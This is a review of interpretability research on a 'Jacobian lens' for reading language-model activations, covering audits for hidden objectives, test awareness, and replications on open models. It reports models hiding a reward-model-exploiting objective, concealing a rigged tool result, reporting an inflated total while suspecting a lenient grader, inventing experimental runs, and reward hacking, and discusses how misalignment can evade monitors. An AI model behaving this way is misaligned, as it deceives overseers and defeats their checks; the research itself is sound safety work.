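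Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained the second model, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, to believe that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model tries to satisfy these biases while hiding that it does so. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the Jacobian lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies. Both words appeared consistently, even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and were most common on prompts where one of the biases applied. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a version trained without the hidden objective. The logit lens found neither word in the model with the hidden objective.

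This result is more specific than the list of deception words, because "reward" and "bias" describe this model's particular objective. But Gurnee and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues had given teams of researchers the harder task of investigating the model without knowing its objective. Most of the top entries were ordinary words for an assistant, such as "ai", "chat" and "bot". Someone who didn't already suspect the objective would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among them, and might not have had a clean version of the model for comparison.

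The same problem affects the blackmail experiment, where the researchers chose their 28 tokens from readouts of the six prompts they then used for the ablation. This is reasonable for testing whether those representations matter, but it doesn't show how well a list made in advance would work on new prompts. To measure that, they would have to choose the tokens using one set of scenarios and test the ablation on another.

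### Describing activations in sentences

Gurnee and colleagues checked the lens against natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in sentences instead of listing words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic two months before the lens. It uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into text. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation:

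text = verbalizer(h)

ĥ = reconstructor(text)

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the passages that produced the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text from which the reconstructor could recover h. They report that the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second. This fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the activations' average squared distance from their mean.

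The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Because the two copies train together, they could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hurt the reconstruction only slightly. False statements are a bigger problem. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. The overall theme is usually right, and statements that recur at neighboring tokens are more reliable. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for statements about the input text, which anyone can check, not for those about what the model believes.

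To test whether the descriptions capture something the model uses, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt whose hidden settings rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the description of one activation, changing the reward to a penalty. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Because the edit contained no number, this is better evidence that the model uses the described information than a swap that inserts the expected answer.

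The two methods can also give different impressions of the same behavior. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues examined a similar case, in which "hiding" appeared in the lens before the wrong result came back, when there was nothing yet to conceal. They attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, but someone who saw only the word could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a plan to deceive.

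### Scoring awareness of a test

To compare the two methods on many transcripts, Gurnee and colleagues reduced each readout to one number:

score = mean log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − mean log-probability of 100 control words

The score is an average over the workspace layers. The control words were common nouns such as "recipe" and "bicycle". With natural logarithms, a score of 1 means the two test words are typically about 2.7 times as probable in the readout as the control words, and a score of 3 means about 20 times.

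They applied both methods to Opus 4.6 at about 94,000 positions, all at the start of its turns in a set of audit transcripts. The NLA descriptions indicated unspoken awareness of a test at only 198 of them. When the researchers compared these with 594 of the other positions, the two-word score had an AUC of 0.853. This is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The agreement is substantial for a score built from two words. But both methods use the same model's activations and could respond to text that looks artificial, whether or not the model concludes that it is being tested.

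A model's belief that it is in a test can't be observed directly. The researchers therefore repeated three experiments that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used to check whether a measurement moves in the expected direction:

| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Steering the model toward or away from the idea of a test | rose and fell as expected on all six sets of tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look like real use | fell on all 11 sets, with a statistically clear drop on eight |
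| Comparing 16 evaluations with real use | 12 scored above coding sessions, and 10 above ordinary conversations |

The steering check is easy to pass, because a direction that separates tests from conversations may promote the word "simulation" directly. The rewrites are more informative, but they may also have removed test-like wording from the prompts, and a concept often appears in the readout just because the prompt mentions it. In the last comparison, six of the 16 evaluations scored no higher than ordinary conversations. The model may not have recognized those tests, or two words may not be enough to detect that it did. Some ordinary conversations could also score high because they are about novels, where "fictional" is a natural word. Gurnee and colleagues present the score only as a proof of concept and suggest using more words and having a language model filter out such cases.

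### An automated auditor

Companies increasingly have AI agents read transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such an agent could use the lens. The agent, Opus 4.6, had to decide whether each of eighteen claims about Opus 4.6's internal states in six transcripts was true. It could request the lens's top 25 words at any token, from a single layer. A language model then scored the agent's work on each claim out of ten, with half the points for the answer and half for the evidence.

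| Transcript | Claims | Lens compared with NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to blackmail and never mentions a test | 1 | about the same |
| Writes a couplet ending in "rabbit" | 4 | about the same |
| Silently replaces the calculator's wrong answer | 4 | about the same |
| Repeatedly works out 24 but answers 48 | 3 | about the same |
| Answers an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Gives an even number when asked for an odd one | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

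One claim about the even-number transcript concerned whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected it was being tested. The lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator called weak and ambiguous evidence. That seems fair, since three words can't express a belief about a grader as precisely as a sentence can.

The Russian transcript raises more doubt about the lens. The user writes in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replies in Russian. According to the NLA descriptions, the model represented the user as Russian from the start, before the word "vodka". The lens showed no Russian-related words there, so the investigator rejected the claim. But independent evidence supports the NLA descriptions. The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and they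 found faulty training data in which someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The lens therefore probably missed a real representation, although it might have shown it at other layers.

The other claims were judged mainly against earlier NLA findings, which favors the investigator equipped with the NLA. Those findings are an unreliable standard because the NLA makes false statements at a substantial rate, and the lens gets no credit for anything the NLA missed. All the investigators could also read the transcript, and the comparison doesn't include one without an interpretability tool. A capable model might guess from the transcript alone that a strange even number had something to do with a rule rewarding even numbers. The scores therefore don't show how much the lens contributed, even on the four transcripts where it did well.

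### What a clean readout leaves open

The reward-hacking model shows how a misaligned model can have a clean readout. Gurnee and colleagues describe the model as broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning and before safety training. Yet they found no deception words at any stage on prompts unrelated to coding. They attribute this to the misalignment being specific to coding, which fits the final version, after safety training, better than the one before it. An auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have seen nothing wrong in the readout of either version.

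Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient. Misbehavior that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and run outside the J-space, as line wrapping seems to. A plan whose central idea has no single-token name might appear only in fragments or not at all. Some readouts make no sense to human readers, and nobody knows whether they are noise or content people fail to recognize. Training can also change which words appear, as it did in the reflection experiment, so deception words could become less frequent after safety training without a proportional drop in misbehavior.

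In two system cards published after the lens, Anthropic's own analyses of model internals used NLAs and did not mention the lens. For Opus 5, Anthropic had an AI investigator search for differences between the model's internal states and its text. In one case, the model detected that it was counting an expense twice but reported the inflated total without disclosing the error. The NLA descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt never mentioned a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a reply claiming that one version of a game program had won "in my runs", although the model had no way to run the program. The NLA descriptions indicated that it was inventing the experiment. Descriptions written as sentences are easier to compare with a transcript than a list of words containing "fake".

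For both models, the investigator worked on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and the activations came from early snapshots. Using flagged transcripts leaves out most conduct that looked fine, where concealed reasoning would be hardest to find by other means. The lens uses little enough compute to cover that gap, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, whereas an NLA has to generate a paragraph for every activation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens to select transcripts for closer review.

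The states of interest are hard to screen for because they are rare. Suppose a threshold on the awareness score selected 80% of the positions that the NLA flagged and a quarter of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.853 allows. Among the 94,000 positions, it would select about 158 of the 198 flagged ones and more than 23,000 others. The NLA would have flagged only about one in 150 of the selected positions, so a useful screen would need a much more selective score than the two-word version.

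## Applying the method to other models and architectures

Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens on Claude, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers have to test it on open models. Most of these are less capable than Claude, and some process text differently. If a result does not replicate in one of them, the cause may be a difference in the model, a failure of the lens or an error in the original claim.

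### Ordinary transformers

*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* repeats Anthropic's tests most closely. For it, Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built their own versions of the six prompt sets for Qwen3.6-27B. The lens recovered unspoken concepts on the multilingual and typo prompts, and swaps on the multilingual prompts changed the answers as expected. Scores on the association prompts were low, but Nanda counts the result as a success because relevant words ranked well above others. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker.

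On two-step factual prompts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. In Claude, by contrast, the intermediate swaps took effect earlier. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related. Wang and Reid's two-step swaps succeeded on 52% of 90 prompts in the same model, but a success rate alone can't rule out that the vectors already contained the answers.

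Qwen's vocabulary also allowed a new kind of observation, because some of its Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appeared in the readout at the ends of puns, lines of verse and other ambiguous sentences. Steering against their vectors made the model miss the intended meaning more often. For example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice instead of noticing the pun. Ablating the same vectors had little effect, so the result is preliminary.

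The Jacobian lens has had worse results on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* also covers GPT-2 medium, where the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in only one of 23 layers, by a single rank. It was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, even though its average includes effects on later positions. Excluding the first 32 tokens of each passage from the fit improved the correct answer's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. A similar change made no meaningful difference in Claude, so fitting the lens may require more care in small models.

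The GPT-2 tests did not look for unspoken concepts, but *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* includes such a test on Pythia-2.8B, a larger but still modest transformer. The Jacobian lens beat the logit and tuned lenses on all six prompt sets, although it recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. Editing the concepts hardly worked, however. Coordinate swaps produced the requested two-step answer on only 3 of 80 prompts, and on none of the 19 that the model normally answers correctly.

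Some swaps may fail because researchers make them at the wrong layer. *MicroLens* (2026) reports that, on a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", replacing "undue" with "rural" makes the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the lens shows formatting tokens instead of either word, and from layer 21 on, later positions have already received the information they use from the word. No layer works for the pair "comfortable" and "unfold", because the lens first ranks "comfortable" near the top at layer 23, after later positions have received that information.

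The lens may also need refitting for each version of a model. For example, *Silent Dissent* (2026) refits it for an instruction-tuned Gemma model because the ready-made lens was fitted to the base model. Refitting takes little enough compute for hobbyists to do it. *JLence* implements the method from scratch on a Mac for four models with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Reading and intervening in Minerva-7B

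Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the lens to look for facts that a model represents but does not state. They studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, which was trained from scratch, mostly on Italian and English text. They tested 25 facts, each with five ways of introducing a falsehood. When a question merely presupposed the falsehood, as in one about the population of "London, capital of France", the model went along with it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model answered incorrectly for only one to four facts.

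The model made 29 errors. In 25 of them, the Jacobian lens ranked the true answer among its top ten tokens somewhere between 61% and 94% depth, and Davide and Collovà call these answers suppressed. The logit lens met the same criterion in 21. In all four cases where the lenses disagreed, only the Jacobian lens found the answer, but a split this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. A cutoff of 25 would also have removed the difference, because the Jacobian lens ranked the four answers 8th or 9th and the logit lens ranked them 17th to 21st. Neither count shows that the model recognized the falsehood, since any question that mentions France may bring "Paris" into the readout.

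The researchers then removed the J-lens vector for the false name while the model wrote its answer. Two people who didn't know which edit had produced which answer judged that this corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made three worse. Removing a random direction corrected none. Removing the direction of a linear probe that classified premises as true or false with 77% accuracy also corrected none.

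However, removing the plain unembedding direction for the false name worked about as well as removing the J-lens vector. An automatic word check found that the true answer returned in 12 cases after removing the unembedding direction and in 13 after removing the J-lens vector. Davide and Collovà conclude that the Jacobian is useful for reading a model but not for intervening in it. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. The advantage in reading consists of four borderline cases, and the tie in intervening comes from late layers, where the two lenses' vectors are also similar in Claude. Their lens also used only 100 passages.

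### Looped transformers

Unlike a standard transformer, a looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Wang and Reid used two looped models to test whether workspace-like properties survive this recurrence. Ouro-2.6B goes through all of its layers four times, and its developers trained the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeated 16 times in these experiments, and two closing layers. It feeds the output of the opening layers into every repetition, and its developers trained only the final output to predict the next token.

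A lens fitted to the final output mostly failed in both models, and in Ouro's first three loops it returned punctuation. When Wang and Reid fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, the missing concepts appeared. For the riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country, the loop 1 readout contained "boots" and "footwear", and the loop 2 readout contained "Italy".

Wang and Reid think that Ouro turns each loop's result into something close to a next-token prediction, from which the next loop has to work out "Italy" again. Their swaps support this. They repeated Anthropic's test of one swap under several questions, with edits in different loops:

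| Loops in which they made the swap | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

When a swap in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached 7th place by the end of that loop, then fell to 44th as later loops restored the original answer. A swap in loop 4 came too late, because the original answer already ranked first by then.

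In Huginn, a lens works only within about two repetitions of its target. On a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, lenses aimed at different repetitions all read out "Tokyo", so the concept was readable from the second repetition almost to the end. Huginn keeps recomputing the concept from the prompt rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid replaced the input to each repetition with the input from another prompt, the output switched to that prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the replacement began at the twelfth repetition. When they cut the input off, the answer disappeared from the readout within one repetition.

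Wang and Reid conclude that looped transformers have a workspace, with different points of access. The concepts can be read and edited in both models, but neither model sustains them by itself, whereas the brain's workspace is supposed to.

### Three kinds of null result

Many of the tests on these models came out negative, and Wang and Reid distinguish three reasons.

A model may lack the ability that a test requires. Huginn's readout always contained the passage's language when a question depended on it, yet the model answered none of the eight questions correctly. Swaps changed only 6% of its answers to two-step questions, but it answered only 28% of those questions correctly without any edit.

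The readout may be too weak to recover what the model represents. Wang and Reid counted how many words from a list remained readable and got 0.7 for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.4 for Ouro, which has a tenth as many parameters. The smaller model is unlikely to have remembered more. Switching from ranked lists to sparse decomposition at least doubled the counts in every model, so the counts are better evidence about the readout than about memory.

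The method may also be unable to detect the information at all, as with content that has no influence on the output.

These distinctions are useful, but all three explain a null result without counting it against the original claim. A null result can also mean that a model doesn't use a shared representation for the task. To tell this apart from a weak readout, researchers need evidence from outside the lens, such as patching between prompts, that the information is there and that the model uses it.

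### Residual stream and recurrent state in Mamba

Mamba models have no attention. Each layer instead keeps a recurrent state, a store of fixed size that it updates at every token:

new state = A × old state + B × input

output = C × new state + D × input

These states, rather than attention, carry information forward through the text. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, the same two researchers asked whether the residual stream or the state holds the concepts that the lens finds in transformers. They fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the state. Both map to the final layer, so their outputs can be added. For Mamba-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, the recovery scores on the usual scale from 0 to 1 were:

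| Prompt set | Residual stream | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Multilingual | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Order of operations | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Poetry | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Association | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Typo | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In three other Mamba models, the better of two state lenses beat the residual lens on four or five of the six sets. So concepts can be read from both the state and the residual stream, but usually better from the state.

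A concept can also stay readable in the state while it disappears from the residual stream. One prompt asked what lies across the northern border of the state where the Space Needle is located. In one layer's state, "Seattle" ranked first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, it dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border", then returned. The model needs to identify Washington to answer the question, so "Seattle" may be only an association. The pattern also doesn't hold for every prompt. On a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" appeared late in the residual stream and never reached the state's top 100, yet the model answered correctly.

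Adding a concept to the recurrent state sometimes let a model name it as an injected thought. Mamba-3 did so on 49 of 101 trials, and Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention, on 93 of 99. Mamba-1 never did, and Mamba-2 did four times. In the looped models, this ability had been associated with training every loop to predict the next token. Neither Mamba-3 nor Nemotron-3.5 has loops, so that training isn't necessary when the concept is added to a recurrent state.

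Editing concepts to change the answers to other questions was much less successful. Swapping coordinates in both places at once produced the intended two-step answer on 6 to 15 of 90 prompts in the three Mamba models tested and Nemotron. These models answered only 20 to 49 of the prompts correctly without edits, so the swaps may have failed partly because the models are poor at such questions.

### Sign-guarded steering

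Unlike a coordinate swap, which moves back toward the source where the target is already larger, the edit that *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* proposes always moves toward the target. If a and b are the source and target vectors, scaled to length 1, it computes

h_new = h + |h · a| (b − a)

The absolute value is there to keep the edit from lowering the amount of the target. Take a = (1, 0), the target b = (0, 1) and h = (−2, 1). A coordinate swap gives (1, −2), which lowers the amount of the target from 1 to −2. The edit with the absolute value gives (−4, 3), which raises it to 3.

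The researchers compared the two edits on the report test, where the target has to reach the model's five most likely answers:

| Model | Coordinate swap | Sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 61% | 75% |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% |

The edits were not matched in size, which may account for some of the gain. But their direction also matters. When edits to Mamba-2's state were limited to a small fixed size, guarded steering succeeded on 49 of 335 trials, while random directions never succeeded.

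Sign-guarded steering is better at making a model say a word, but it hasn't proved more useful for testing whether the model reasons with a concept. The report test only requires the model to favor the new word, while a two-step question requires it to use the new concept. If a question asks for a scientist's first name and the edit replaces Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac", not "Newton". On two-step questions, guarded steering often made the model output the new concept itself. In Mamba-3, guarded edits of the state alone gave the requested answer on 16 of 90 prompts, and also editing the residual stream reduced this to zero.

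### Moving vectors between models

Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families to see whether they arrange their J-lens vectors in the same way. They used CKA to measure whether words that are close together in one model are also close in another. In late layers, the average score between models from different families was 0.78. The unembeddings alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement is present without the Jacobian.

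They then looked for the rotation R that best carries one model's vectors onto another's:

R minimizes Σ ‖R v_A − v_B‖²

where v_A and v_B are the two models' vectors for the same word, after subtracting each model's average. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can work only if the two arrangements have nearly the same shape. The researchers fitted R on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering with a rotated vector changed the scores of other words in much the same pattern as steering with the receiving model's own vector, with a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78.

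The match extends to models that process images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. Adding it to one half of an image of two dogs made the model report an elephant in that half only. Across similar tests with other objects and language models, this worked 92% of the time. On a plain gray image, the model still named the new object 26% of the time, so some of the effect doesn't depend on the picture.

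Qwen3-VL's training included pictures paired with text, which could explain the match, so the researchers also tested 19 image classifiers trained without text. Rotated vectors raised the score of the intended class in all 437 pairings with language models, but only by about a fifth as much as the receiving model's own vectors. Image models trained without labels, and those trained only to match images with captions, did not show this alignment.

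The similar shapes suggest that J-lens vectors are not arbitrary products of one training run. This similarity doesn't show that any of these models has a workspace, because two models could have similarly arranged J-lens vectors even if each used a separate circuit for every task.

### Which findings other groups have repeated

In their two studies, Wang and Reid ran most of Anthropic's behavioral tests on eight open models. Four are Mamba models or hybrids, and the other four are transformers. The table compares the transformers with Claude, but the rates are only roughly comparable because the prompts and the details of the edits differ.

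| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct two-step answers without an edit | nearly all | 63% | 48% | 28% | 21% |
| Swap changes a two-step answer | 70% | 52% | 29% | 6% | 6% |
| Same swap works across four questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% | 7% |
| Swap changes the reported concept | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% | 61% |
| Model names an injected concept | over half | 0% | 31% | 0% | 2% |

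Changing a reported concept works in all of these transformers, but this test depends the most on how the vectors are defined. The two-step results are lower in models that are worse at answering the questions, as would be expected if weak models are part of the problem. The best independent evidence for sharing between tasks is that the same swaps redirected about 40% of answers in both Qwen3.6-27B and Ouro.

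Other findings hold in some models but not others. Qwen3.6-27B switches between two blended countries about as sharply as Claude seems to, with a transition width of 0.10. The width is 0.41 in Pythia and 0.55 in Ouro, closer to the 0.8 of a proportional response. When Claude was asked for a text's line length, its readout contained numbers, but the right number ranked first in Qwen's readout in only 9% of cases. Even closely related models can differ. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, ablating the ten most active J-lens directions impaired the ability to track who did what to whom in Gemma-3-27B, but not in Gemma-3-12B.

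None of these studies repeats the reflection training, the blackmail experiment or the measurements of MLP gain and attention heads. The measurements would be the easiest to repeat, since they require little more than a fitted lens and the model's weights, which are already available for several open models.
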